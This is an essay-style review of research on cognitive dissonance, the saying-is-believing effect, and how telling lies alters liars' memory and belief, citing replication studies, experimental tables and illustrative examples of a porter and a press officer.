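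*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports by far the largest test. It was based on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Cooper, in which 30 students wrote about banning alcohol on campus. That experiment found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology. The typical effect was 0.81 in one review that pooled many experiments of this kind and 0.51 in another.

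The new study recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. About two weeks before the laboratory session, most had given their opinion of a tuition increase in a survey that also covered other subjects. (In Norway the policy was harder exams instead, and in Iran it was classes at 6 a.m.) In the laboratory, the students were told that a university committee was considering the policy and wanted arguments. They had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs.

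One group wrote in favour of the policy after the experimenter reminded them that it was "completely up to you" and they signed a form confirming they understood this. Another wrote in favour after the experimenter told them to begin. A third group heard that they could refuse, but they wrote essays suggesting other topics for future committees. Vaidis and colleagues removed people who had guessed the purpose of the study or who would not be at the same university the next year. They also dropped one laboratory where more than half the students had withdrawn or had their session disrupted, which left 3,822 people for the main analysis. Unlike many earlier researchers, they kept students who disobeyed the essay instructions, since removing them could leave a group that was easier to persuade.

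| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy after writing (1–9) | Change since the earlier survey | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote in favour, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Wrote in favour, told to begin | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote on other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

Students who were told they could refuse felt freer, but they did not change their attitude more. Among those who wrote in favour, the effect of choice on support for the policy was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. On attitude change it was 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.11). The study was large enough to detect an effect of 0.2 reliably, so an effect close to the size of those in the earlier literature is unlikely. Removing the students who had disobeyed the instructions made no real difference, and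 the results did not vary significantly between laboratories.

Writing in favour of the policy did make students oppose it less strongly than before, though they still opposed it. Those who wrote in favour by choice supported the policy 0.26 standard deviations more (0.18 to 0.34) than students who wrote on other topics, and their attitudes had changed by 0.31 standard deviations more (0.22 to 0.41). That is about half a point on the nine-point scale.

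Students who argued for the policy also felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote on other topics. Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence for dissonance and against Bem's theory. But the discomfort may not have caused the change in attitude. Among students who chose to write in favour, those who felt worse ended up liking the policy less. Changing their minds may have made people feel better, or those who hated the policy most may have found the essay most unpleasant and been the hardest to persuade. Comparing students who wrote in favour with those who wrote other essays can't show whether discomfort caused the change, because only the first group had both contradicted their own view and spent several minutes thinking of reasons for the opposite one.

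The researchers also suggest that the results may fit Festinger's original theory, which stressed inconsistency more than choice. That is hard to accept given Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 formula, in which pressure to make a statement reduces dissonance. Students who were told to write should therefore have had less dissonance, but their essays changed their attitudes just as much, as one would expect from self-persuasion.

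### The dispute over perceived choice

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones replied that the students who were told to write had not felt forced. These students' average rating of 4.44 was near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt enough responsibility to experience dissonance too. In *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data by how free each student had felt, rather than by what the experimenter had said. Students who argued for the policy moved towards it only if they reported a high degree of choice. David Lishner also found that perceived choice was associated with greater attitude change. Some critics suggested that modern consent forms, or even the habit of clicking to accept cookies, might have made it harder to make students really feel they had no choice.

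Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied for the replication team. They looked at 61 earlier studies that reported how free people had felt. Their own low-choice students did feel freer than those in most of these studies, but nine studies had reported even higher ratings from low-choice participants, and researchers had still interpreted the results as support for dissonance theory. They also pointed out that the reanalysis showed only a correlation. A student who strongly opposes higher fees may feel less free when writing in favour of them and also be less willing to change her mind. Among students who wrote on other topics, those who felt freer became less favourable to the policy, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

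The experimenter's instructions provide a better test than the correlation because they were randomly assigned. Telling students they could refuse raised their feeling of choice by about two points but changed their attitudes by somewhere between −0.13 and 0.19 points. If feeling free changes attitudes proportionally, each extra point of felt freedom adds less than a tenth of a point of attitude change. If the feeling only has to pass some threshold, the instructions should still have raised some students above it. The critics' explanation could still be right if the students' ratings merely repeated what the experimenter had told them rather than reflecting how free they felt, but then the reanalysis, which relies on the same ratings, would be much weaker evidence.

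The Harmon-Joneses raised other possible problems, including the stress of the pandemic, the length of the essays and a short task at the start of the session that might have made the topic seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues replied that if a brief unrelated task can abolish dissonance, dissonance should rarely occur in daily life, where people have nearly always just been doing something else. Another critic noted in *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* that the researchers reported no pilot study. They had tried out 15 essay topics in advance, but this did not test whether the whole procedure worked.

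In a column republished by QOSHE as *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), the Harmon-Joneses asked why anyone would choose to repeat the 1983 study, when only one of its two experiments had found the expected change in attitude. They also cited an experiment in which the language model GPT-4o showed a similar effect of choice. Their complaint about the 1983 study is fair, but it also suggests that the effect was never very dependable. Sleegers and colleagues reviewed 104 earlier experiments that used essays and varied choice, and found an average of about 17 people per group. Detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology would usually take 86. None of the earlier researchers had registered their plans in advance, so no one can know how many unsuccessful experiments went unpublished.

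Dissonance theory also lost some of its best-known evidence in 2025. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger and two colleagues described a small group who expected a flood to destroy much of the world. When the flood did not come, they reported, the believers became more committed and began seeking converts. Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue that the group had sought converts before the predicted date and gave up its beliefs soon after, and that the researchers had interfered in its affairs. The Harmon-Joneses reply that the theory never predicted that believers would always keep their beliefs, or keep them forever, and that it now rests on controlled experiments. Whichever side is right, the group's members sincerely believed the prophecy, so the case is not evidence about liars.

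### Lying under orders

The replication gives little reason to expect that people who are ordered to say something are less likely to come to believe it than people who are free to refuse. Textbooks usually teach that both orders and good pay make belief less likely, because they give people an excuse for what they say. If so, a press officer who has to defend a policy would be less likely to come to believe her own statements than a volunteer who defends it for nothing. The replication did not vary payment, so the evidence for the contrast between $1 and $20 still comes mainly from small, old experiments.

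Arguing for a position changed the students' views, and the press officer argues for positions every day. If self-persuasion is the right explanation, reading out somebody else's statement should be less likely to convince her than writing her own.

The students who argued for higher fees were not lying, however. The committee had asked for arguments "whatever one's personal opinion", so nobody would have taken the essays as sincere. Festinger and Carlsmith's students did lie, to someone who seemed to believe them, but about a matter of taste on which they had no strong feelings. A liar who knows a fact that contradicts the lie has more to explain away than either group. The effect may also be brief, since the students rated the policy immediately after writing about it and the researchers did not ask them again later.

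## The saying-is-believing effect

The students who argued for higher tuition fees were contradicting an opinion they already held, but people also slant what they say when they haven't yet formed an opinion. Suppose a waiter can't decide what to make of a new chef who throws away any dish that isn't perfect. If the manager likes the chef, the waiter tells her that the chef has high standards. If she dislikes the chef, the waiter says that he wastes food. Psychologists call this audience tuning, which means adjusting a message to fit the listener's known attitude. Neither description is a lie, since both fit what the waiter has seen. But speakers later tend to remember and judge a subject in line with their slanted message. This is called the saying-is-believing effect.

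### The standard procedure

The psychologists Tory Higgins and Steven Rholes first demonstrated the effect in 1978, and most later researchers have followed their procedure closely. A student reads a short essay about a man, called Donald in the original study and Michael in many later ones. The student must then describe him, without naming him, for another volunteer who is said to know him and who will try to pick him out from a group. The experimenter mentions in passing that this listener, who is fictitious in most versions, likes or dislikes the man.

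Each passage of the essay fits a flattering word and an unflattering one about equally well. Michael rarely changes his mind once he has decided on something, so he could be called persistent or stubborn. He sees few people outside work and doesn't feel he needs anyone's help, so he could be called independent or aloof.

After writing the description, the student usually spends about ten minutes on an unrelated task, then writes out the original essay from memory as exactly as possible. Two raters, who don't know what the student heard about the listener, score both the description and the recalled essay from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive).

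Researchers often ask students to recall the essay about Michael rather than give their opinion of him, because people who want to seem fair can easily adjust an opinion. A student who read only that Michael seldom changed his mind, but recalls reading that he was stubborn, has mistaken an interpretation for the text. This error is milder than believing something the evidence contradicts.

Higgins and Rholes found that people who had read an essay about a man described him more favourably to a listener who liked him, and later recalled the essay more favourably too. This slant in recall appeared even when people did not try to recall the essay until two weeks later. People in a control condition learned the listener's attitude, read the essay and expected to write a description, but never wrote one. Their recall showed no slant, so knowing what the listener thought was not enough to produce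 it.

### From word choice to shared reality

Early explanations focused on what happens while people write. Someone who chooses the word "stubborn" may remember the whole essay as being about a stubborn person. Writing an unfavourable description also means reviewing the unfavourable parts of the essay and neglecting the rest, and people generally remember their own words better than words they have read. If these processes fully explained the effect, nothing the audience did after the description was finished would alter it.

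Higgins later proposed that the effect depends on shared reality, the sense that another person sees the matter the same way. An ambiguous essay leaves readers unsure what Michael is like, and agreeing with somebody who knows him relieves the uncertainty. *Shared Reality* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine, 2009) sets four conditions for shared reality. First, the speaker must think that speaker and listener share a belief or feeling, not just a behavior. Second, the belief or feeling must be about the same thing. Third, the speaker must want to understand that thing or to feel close to the listener. Fourth, the speaker must feel that the two have connected. The speaker can meet these conditions while being wrong about what the listener thinks, because they depend on the speaker's impression.

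*Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) separated the two explanations by varying what speakers heard after they finished writing. In the first experiment, 65 students at the University of Cologne described Michael to a supposed volunteer called Armin. Ten minutes later, the experimenter told some of them that Armin had recognised Michael from the description, and told the others that he had not.

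In the second experiment, 66 students heard nothing about whether Armin had succeeded, and nearly all assumed he had. Some thought Armin was a fellow student, while others thought he was training to be a hairdresser at a nearby vocational school. The researchers chose hairdressing trainees because students in a pretest had felt little similarity to them but had still slanted their descriptions to suit the trainees. A third experiment, with 127 students, varied both Armin's background and his success.

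Students slanted their descriptions in every condition. The table gives the average slant in what they later recalled.

| Listener | News about the listener | Recall if he liked Michael | Recall if he disliked Michael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer (experiment 1) | Recognised Michael | 0.84 | −0.63 | 1.47 |
| Volunteer (experiment 1) | Failed | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Fellow student (experiment 2) | None | 0.91 | −0.82 | 1.73 |
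| Trainee hairdresser (experiment 2) | None | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Fellow student (experiment 3) | Recognised Michael | 1.22 | −0.72 | 1.94 |
| Fellow student (experiment 3) | Failed | −0.13 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| Trainee hairdresser (experiment 3) | Recognised Michael | 0.28 | −0.57 | 0.85 |
| Trainee hairdresser (experiment 3) | Failed | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.03 |

The slant in recall almost disappeared whenever Armin failed. Labels and rehearsal cannot explain this, because the students who heard of the failure had already written descriptions as slanted as the others'. The result also suggests that writing the description had not erased the essay from memory, since these students' recall of it was still balanced on average. Students seem to have remembered both the essay and their own description, and to have relied on the description only when they had reason to trust it.

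Armin's background made a less consistent difference. Neither gap for a trainee who had not failed was statistically significant, but with about 16 people per group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. In *Adjusting shared reality*, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins again found no slant in recall when speakers addressed someone from another social group and the experimenter merely passed on the news of success.

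In the second and third experiments, students also rated how far one could trust Armin's judgement of other people. Those who trusted him more had more slanted recall. In the third experiment, the correlation between the tone of the description and that of the recalled essay was 0.44 among students with high trust and 0.01 among those with low trust.

The students may have been weighing evidence. Armin supposedly knew Michael, so his liking for Michael was some evidence that Michael was likeable, and his failure to recognise Michael from the description was some evidence that the description was wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues considered a related objection, that Armin's failure merely discouraged students from repeating what they had written. They replied that the students had also come to trust Armin's judgement less, which discouragement would not explain. But somebody weighing the evidence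 might well lose confidence in a man who cannot recognise his own acquaintance. On either view, writing the slanted description was not enough to make the students rely on it; they also had to trust the listener.

Word choice and rehearsal may still help explain how memory changes once that trust exists. Ullrich Wagner and colleagues found in 2024 that sharing a view with a listener makes traits that fit the view easier to retrieve, according to *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect* (Yin and Liu, 2025).

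### Slanting for money, politeness or amusement

Speakers who knowingly slant a description for some other purpose have less reason to trust it. Echterhoff and colleagues review experiments from 2008 that tested whether such speakers still come to believe what they said. Some speakers had a financial incentive to match the listener's attitude, and others had to amuse the listener with an exaggerated caricature of Michael. Both groups slanted their descriptions more than people who followed the standard procedure, but their recall showed no such slant. They also trusted the listener's view and their own descriptions less.

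In another of these experiments, German students described the man to a German or a Turkish listener. They slanted the description toward the listener's attitude equally in both cases, but their recall of the essay matched that attitude only if the listener was German. Students with a Turkish listener more often said that they had actively tried to adapt. The researchers concluded that these students were being polite or trying not to seem prejudiced. This is plausible, although the students had not been asked to be polite.

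In *Shared-Reality Effects on Memory*, Kopietz, Hellmann and colleagues (2010) had about half of 156 students at Bielefeld University follow the standard procedure and told the rest to describe Michael positively or negatively to suit the listener. The instructed students slanted their descriptions more, but their recall did not follow the listener's attitude and, if anything, leaned slightly the other way. The correlation between description and recall was 0.45 in the standard group and −0.01 in the instructed group. Students who exaggerated may have noticed it and overcorrected, though the researchers found no sign of this among those who had slanted their descriptions the most.

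The same experiment also tested whether it matters when participants learn the listener's attitude. In earlier work they had always learned it before reading the essay, so it might have affected how they read it. Kopietz and colleagues told half of the students only afterwards, and this made no clear difference. The waiter could therefore watch the chef for a week, learn only then what the manager thinks of him, and still remember the week in a way that fits her opinion.

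Alexander Todorov got a partly different result in 2002. Explicitly telling people to suit their listener removed the slant from their impressions of the man but not from their memory of the essay. People who know why they are slanting may therefore correct their opinions while still misremembering the facts behind them. The other experiments also don't prove that slanting for gain has no effect, since experiments with small groups can easily miss a weak effect.

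These findings seem to conflict with the Munich experiment, in which people became more confident when they could earn money by persuading an employer. But the employer might have doubted them, so real confidence was useful. A speaker who earns money by agreeing with a listener has no doubts to overcome and gains nothing more by believing the description, so the evolutionary theory gives no reason to expect self-deception in that case.

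### When the listener's opinion is enough

If the effect depends mainly on trust in the listener, people might adopt the listener's view even without slanting what they say. A second experiment by Kopietz and colleagues unexpectedly found this. They had 74 students interpret pictures of social situations, then told them, at random, that they were good or poor judges of other people. Students told they were poor judges slanted their descriptions of Michael to suit the listener, and their recall of the essay was slanted the same way. Those told they were good judges did not slant their descriptions, but their recall still leaned towards the listener's view, and the size of this bias did not differ significantly between the two groups. Kopietz and colleagues suggested that the "good judges" might have treated the listener's attitude as extra information about Michael.

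In a 2007 experiment by Higgins and colleagues, people who never wrote a description showed no slant in recall when they expected one listener, as in 1978. When they expected three listeners who shared an attitude, their recall slanted towards that attitude. Agreement among listeners can evidently bias recall even when people don't put a description into words.

The effect can also occur despite distrust between groups. Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins (2017), in *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, again had Germans address Turkish listeners. This time the speakers' recall followed the listener's attitude if the man they described was also Turkish, presumably because they thought a Turkish listener would judge him better. Their recall also followed the listeners' attitude when three Turkish listeners agreed.

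A listener's expertise alone is not enough to produce the effect. In an experiment that Echterhoff and three colleagues published in 2009, students described an employee to either a student temp or a member of the company's board, who was clearly better qualified to assess staff. The students slanted their descriptions toward the listener's attitude in both cases, but their recall followed that attitude only when the listener was the temp. They also trusted the temp more, on a measure that included willingness to be close to the listener. This counts against the idea that people who tell a superior what he wants to hear generally come to believe it.

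Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022), in *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, studied people who give opposite accounts to different audiences. They had 151 students at Columbia University describe a man called James to two readers, one who liked him and one who disliked him. The students slanted each description to suit its reader. The experimenters then told them that only one of the two readers had recognised James. Recall averaged 0.66 when the reader said to have recognised James was the one who liked him, and −0.01 when it was the one who disliked him. The order in which the students wrote the descriptions made no significant difference.

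This difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly a third of the effect for trusted listeners in Cologne. It had disappeared when 109 of the students tried to recall the essay again a week later, whereas Higgins and Rholes had found an effect after two weeks. The tone of the descriptions could not explain the slant in recall either. Pinelli and colleagues suggested that writing two opposite descriptions is much like writing none, so people rely on the listener who seems to have understood them. If so, the students believed what they had heard about James rather than what they had said about him.

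### How firm the evidence is

Many of these experiments had about 16 people per group, much like the older essay experiments on cognitive dissonance. The Cologne researchers chose their sample sizes to detect a very large effect, about 1.2 standard deviations. Most of the work comes from Higgins, Gerald Echterhoff and their collaborators, although others, including Todorov, have found the effect. Echterhoff and colleagues pooled the experiments in their 2017 article, and the results suggested that the slant in recall grows as people have more reason to accept the listener's view. Pooling gives a more precise estimate, but it doesn't test whether independent laboratories would find the same thing, as the 39-laboratory study did for dissonance.

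Researchers also have to exclude people who see through the cover story. Pinelli and colleagues left out 36 of 187 students, mostly because they seemed suspicious. People who doubt that a listener exists may be less likely to trust one, so the remaining students may show a stronger effect than the full sample would.

Yin and Liu had 70 students in Tianjin describe one person by typing a message and another face to face, each time to a real listener, who was a research assistant posing as a participant. In person, the listener could nod or frown but not speak. In both settings, the students' recall was biased toward the listener's attitude. Yin and Liu concluded that the effect was stronger online when the listener disliked the person described, and stronger face to face when the listener liked him.

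Their averages allow a simpler reading. The gap between students whose listener liked the person and those whose listener did not was a little under four points in both settings. Recall was about 1.5 points more favourable face to face, whatever the listener's attitude, perhaps because people are kinder about others in company. Both gaps were more than twice as large as those in Cologne, and it is unclear why. How far the students said they shared the listener's view did not explain the difference between typing and talking, so the experiment supports the effect better than it supports the theory of shared reality.

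### Flatterers, spokespeople and liars

Cognitive dissonance could also explain some of these results, since speakers who had money or orders as an excuse showed less slant in recall. Kopietz and colleagues reply that students who felt more external pressure did not show a smaller slant. This evidence is fairly weak because it relies on a correlation, whereas the experiment assigned the orders at random.

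Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll argued that speakers should feel more dissonance when they hear that their description failed, since they had slanted it for nothing. But some dissonance researchers had found that people come to believe a false statement only when it convinces the listener, which would predict the opposite. The saying-is-believing effect differs from dissonance more clearly in what speakers believe beforehand. A student who has just read an ambiguous essay about Michael may have no settled opinion of him, so calling him persistent creates no conflict to relieve.

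The effect is therefore more likely in a loyal press officer than in a cold liar. Suppose she trusts her minister's judgement and can't tell from the briefing papers whether his new policy will work. If she stresses the encouraging parts when she discusses it with him, she may later remember the papers as more encouraging than they were. A flatterer could change his mind in the same way if he admires the person he flatters, but probably not if he only wants a promotion, because then he knows why he is agreeing.

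The horse dealer's situation differs from that of the students in these experiments. He has seen the horse limp, so the evidence is hardly ambiguous, and he praises the horse for money. The students also shifted towards the listener's view, whereas liars usually try to change it, and the buyer may not yet have an opinion of the horse for the dealer to adopt. A buyer who comes to admire the horse might give him one, much as the running townspeople did for the sentry. But the dealer would then have to trust a judgement that his own praise had produced, and none of these experiments tested whether people do that.

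## How lying changes memory

People who slant a description for money or under orders seem to discount it later because they know why they said it. They can do this only while they remember slanting it, so a liar who remembers a story but forgets inventing it has lost the best reason to doubt it.

Suppose a hotel's night porter sleeps through a theft and, to hide this, tells the police he saw a man in a red jacket leave by the side door. A year later he can picture the jacket, and has to judge whether he saw it or made it up. Psychologists call this kind of judgement source monitoring. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2023) describe the usual theory of source monitoring in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*. Memories carry no record of where they came from, so people infer the source from what a memory is like. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights,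 sounds, feelings and surroundings, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the thinking that went into them.

When the porter first told his story, he had to choose a door, think of some clothes and make sure nothing contradicted the hotel's cameras. If he remembers that effort, he will know he invented the man. But each retelling may add details, such as wet hair or a limp, and takes less thought than the one before. In the end he may have a vivid picture of the man and hardly any memory of making him up.

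Remembering an event also differs from believing that it happened. People believe they were born in a certain town without remembering it. Less often, they remember something vividly but no longer believe it happened to them, perhaps because a brother has convinced them it happened to him. Psychologists call these nonbelieved memories. The porter might picture the red jacket clearly but still know that nobody was there. Many researchers therefore ask for separate ratings of memory and belief, and only the belief ratings can show whether a liar has come to believe the lie.

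### Denying what happened

The effect of a lie on memory seems to depend on the kind of lie, as *When lying changes memory for the truth* (2018) argues. Denials take little effort and mostly lead to forgetting, while inventions take more and can lead to false memories.

Otgaar, Howe and colleagues showed 170 children and adults a six-minute video of an electrician stealing from a house (*The Development of Differential Mnemonic Effects of False Denials and Forced Confabulations*, 2014). In a first interview, one group had to answer every question with a denial, such as "The man did not steal anything". A second group answered only when they were sure, and a third had to answer every question, guessing if necessary. A week later, a different experimenter asked all three groups what they had seen in the video and what they had talked about in the first interview.

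The deniers remembered the video as well as anyone else, but they were more likely to forget what they had discussed. On average, they wrongly said that 0.27 out of five real details discussed in the interview had not come up, compared with 0.05 in the group that answered only when sure. The researchers call this denial-induced forgetting. The effect is small, since an average of 0.27 means that at least 73% of the deniers made no such mistake.

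Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2016), in *Denial-Induced Forgetting*, found the effect again a day after the interview, in 86 students who had looked at pictures and 100 who had watched the video. One possible reason is that a flat denial takes so little thought that people hardly remember making it. In a 2013 experiment by Kathleen Vieira and Sean Lane, people remembered making up descriptions of pictures they had never seen, but were poor at remembering that they had denied seeing pictures they had in fact seen. The deniers may also have understood the question differently, since someone who has said only that there was no key may not feel that he has discussed the key.

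A person who forgets a denial but remembers the event still knows the truth. The main danger is that their statements will be inconsistent. Otgaar and his co-authors point out that some victims of sexual abuse at first deny it, and that investigators may take a muddled account of the interview in which they denied it as a sign of lying.

The second 2016 experiment also tested the effect of denials by other people. The experimenter falsely told some students that certain details they had reported were not in the video. These students had an average of 0.44 nonbelieved memories of real details, compared with 0.04 among students who simply answered honestly. The same contradiction from a supposed fellow participant had no clear effect, perhaps because students thought the experimenter knew better. Students who had denied the details themselves averaged 0.20, which did not differ significantly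 from any other group. An authority's denial may therefore weaken a person's belief in a real detail more than the person's own denials do.

### Pretending to forget

Battista, Mangiulli and colleagues write in *The Effects of Repeated Denials and Fabrication on Memory* that about 20% to 30% of violent offenders claim to have lost some or all of their memory of the crime. Some of them are presumably pretending. In several experiments, people who had feigned amnesia about a mock crime later recalled less of it than people who had told the truth, even though they were now trying to remember.

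People who feign amnesia may remember less because they miss the chance to go over what happened, rather than because of the pretence itself. *Investigating how adopting different deceptive strategies simultaneously affects memory* (2025) tested this using a video of a mock crime. After watching it, some participants answered questions truthfully, others lied by mixing denials, feigned amnesia and inventions, and a third group was not questioned. A week later, the liars recalled fewer correct details and made more errors than the truth-tellers, but the group that had not been questioned did worse than both.

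If the porter had seen the thief and pretended to remember nothing, his memory might therefore have faded much as it would have if nobody had asked him. That gap in his memory would leave him with less evidence against any story he told later, though it isn't itself a false belief.

### Inventing an answer

Researchers usually study invention with a procedure called forced confabulation, which Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza introduced in 1998. Participants watch a video and then have to answer questions about things that were not in it, such as where a character was bleeding. Unlike people who confabulate because of a damaged memory, they know that they are guessing. Some of them later remember seeing what they made up.

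People can invent whole events in this way. In a 2008 experiment, Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza showed participants a scene in which a camp counsellor loses her balance and knocks food off a table. The interviewer then said, falsely, that somebody had played a prank on her, and made participants describe the prank and who was behind it. After a week participants showed little sign of believing their stories, but after eight weeks about half had false memories of the invented events. Chrobak and Zaragoza later argued that people are more likely to adopt an invention if it explains something they really saw. By that reasoning, the porter might come to find his man in the red jacket more believable because the man would explain the missing property, which is real.

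Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2023), in *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect*, pooled the laboratory studies and confirmed that forced confabulation produces false memories. People formed more of them when the interviewer approved their answer, for example by saying "That's right". But the force may not matter, since people who were free to say "I don't know" and answered anyway formed more false memories than those who had to answer. The questions may also contribute to the false memories, because asking where a man was bleeding implies that he bled.

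Age makes a difference too. In the 2014 experiment with the electrician, forced guessing increased false memories only among 6- to 8-year-olds and had no clear effect on adults. Children in that age group who had to guess averaged 1.67 false memories, compared with 0.75 for those who didn't.

Guessers also differ from liars in what they know at the start. A person who has to guess where Eric was bleeding may think the answer could be right, whereas the porter knows he was asleep.

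### Whether telling a lie makes it more believable

Polage (2017), in *The Effect of Telling Lies on Belief in the Truth*, came closer to the porter's situation by asking people to lie about their own past. First, 45 students rated whether various events had happened to them before the age of ten, from 1 (definitely did not happen) to 8 (definitely did). For each student, Polage chose four events that the student thought had not happened, rated 2 where possible. The students then had to convince an interviewer that some of these events were real. They wrote out one lie before telling it, told another without preparation, and prepared a third but never told it. They did nothing with the fourth event. Two weeks later, they rated all the events again.

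| Average rise in belief (points) | Told the lie | Did not tell it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared it | 1.51 | 0.80 |
| Did not prepare it | 1.02 | 0.44 |

Telling a lie raised belief by about 0.65 points more than not telling it (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 1.2). Preparing a lie made no clear difference. Belief in events that nobody lied about also rose, by 0.44 points, probably because Polage had picked events with low ratings, which had more room to rise than to fall.

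On average, a student who started at 2 and told a lie would have ended a little above 3, less sure of the truth but still thinking that the event had not happened. The changes varied widely, so some students moved much further.

The rise has other possible explanations. Polage accepts that some students may have been keeping up the lie when they gave their second ratings. Others may have remembered something real, since liars often borrow from true stories, and a student who searches her memory for material about getting lost might find that she once did get lost. The study relied on the students' own accounts of their childhoods, so Polage could not tell a recovered memory from a false one.

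Polage's first experiment on the subject, in 2004, had found the opposite. A week after lying that certain events had happened to them, students were on average less inclined to believe in those events, an effect known as fabrication deflation. Belief rose in only 10% to 16% of them, which is called fabrication inflation. In a 2012 study, Polage found that inflation was more likely in people who were poor at source monitoring, lied often or felt uncomfortable about lying.

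Polage attributes these mixed results to opposing influences. Making up a story and keeping it consistent takes effort, and remembering that effort reminds the liar that the story is false. A student who is unsure whether she ever broke a window may even decide that she didn't when she finds she has to invent every detail. Rehearsal increases belief by making the story more detailed and easier to tell. Discomfort can also increase belief if people relieve it by forgetting that they lied, as dissonance theory would suggest. The balance may differ between people, since practised liars probably find lying easier and so have less effort to remember.

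This account is plausible but hard to test, because it can explain either a rise or a fall once the result is known. It did predict in advance that unprepared lies, which should take the most effort to tell, would be easier to recognise as false later. The difference in the table is in that direction but is not statistically significant. Polage suggests that the students may have saved effort by reusing true stories. A better test would be to measure how hard and how unpleasant each lie was to tell, and then predict whose belief would rise.

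### Two weeks as somebody else

If rehearsing a lie and adding detail make the liar more likely to believe it, people who live a false life for two weeks should come to believe parts of it. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues tested this at Maastricht University in *Adopting a fictitious autobiography* (2020). The paper opens with the case of Joseph Hirt, who told people for many years that he had escaped from Auschwitz and admitted in 2016 that he had lied.

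Forty of the 79 participants took on the identity of Robin Miller, a business student who loves baking. They practised acting techniques every day for a week and kept a journal about it. After a week's break, they tried to convince an interviewer that they were Robin. The researchers measured belief in three childhood events that went with the role: getting stuck in a tree, baking one's own birthday cake and making cupcakes for a school sale. The other 39 participants wrote and talked about their real childhoods.

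The participants rated the events from 1 (definitely did happen) to 8 (definitely did not), so lower numbers mean more belief. Before the experiment, the actors averaged 5.73 and the control group 5.93. When the actors answered as Robin after the interview, their average fell to 3.61. The researchers then explained the study and asked everyone to answer as themselves, and the actors' average rose back to 5.82, compared with 5.61 in the control group. Only one actor and two people in the control group had changed from thinking the events had not happened to thinking they had. About a year later, 40 people answered again, and the actors averaged 5.64 and the control group 5.65.

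The actors' ratings moved by two points while they were in character and returned as soon as they stopped. A person who is still keeping up a lie can therefore distort a rating by that much, which makes the doubt about Polage's students more serious.

The Maastricht result is strong evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a small one. With groups of this size, the researchers could have missed an increase in the actors' belief, relative to the control group's, of up to about two thirds of a point straight after the study. That is as large as the effect of telling a lie in Polage's experiment. A year later, they could have missed a difference of more than a point. The researchers had also told the actors to lie about only one of the three events, the tree, while the other two merely suited a keen baker. The debriefing then reminded everybody that Robin was fictional, and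 the porter is unlikely to get a similar reminder that he was asleep.

Riesthuis and his co-authors suggest that such an elaborate lie is easy to remember as a lie. If so, a liar may be more likely to come to believe a small, casual invention than a false identity that takes two weeks of work.

People can also repeat invented details without becoming more convinced that the event happened. In *Lying on misleading information*, Battista, Otgaar and Mangiulli (2025) had people read about an accident and then answer questions, some of which contained false details. Some participants lied about those details and others told the truth. When everyone tried to recall the accident honestly a week later, the liars included more invented information than the truth-tellers, but gave lower ratings for their memory of the accident and their belief that it had happened. In a second experiment, people who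 had not answered any questions in the meantime gave even lower ratings than the liars, so a lack of honest rehearsal may again partly explain why the liars' ratings were lower. The ratings covered the accident as a whole, so a liar could have given a lower rating while still believing one of the false details.

### Repeating a lie

Repetition can make a statement seem truer even to people who have no stake in it. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements, such as obscure trivia, and later judge the truth of a longer list that includes some of them. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for the tendency of small studies to report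 larger effects, the estimated difference in ratings was 0.37 standard deviations (0.30 to 0.44). The usual explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to take in and mistake this ease for a sign that it is true.

A liar hears the lie every time he tells it, but he also judges it to be false each time, which seems to greatly weaken the effect of repetition. When people had judged whether the statements were true on first seeing them, the effect was 0.10 and could have been zero. It was 0.42 when they had done something unrelated, such as rating how interesting the statements were. When the first presentation included some sign that a statement was false, the effect reversed to −0.18, so repeated statements seemed less true than new ones. These figures come from different studies, which may also have differed in other ways.

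A liar has better evidence that his statement is false than any of these participants had, because he knows from the start that he is lying. While he remembers that, the illusory truth effect should have little influence on him. Ye and colleagues note that the benefit of initially judging whether a statement is true seems to wear off after about two days. That may be because people soon forget their judgments about trivia. The porter will probably remember for much longer that he slept through a theft. He might sooner forget that he lied about something minor, such as when he locked the side door, and the lie's familiarity could then mislead him.

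The students in Battista and colleagues' experiment did repeat their own false answers. All 121 watched the video of Eric the electrician, then answered 12 questions about it truthfully, with denials or with invented answers. In three more sessions over the next ten days, they answered half of the questions again in the same way. At the end, everyone tried to answer honestly.

The deniers correctly recalled 60% of the details they had denied once and 48% of those they had denied four times. Neither the inventors nor the truth-tellers showed a significant drop. Repeated denial therefore seems to weaken memory of the event itself. The deniers remembered what they had discussed no worse after four denials than after one. They also remembered details they had denied four times better than details that had never come up, of which they recalled only 27%.

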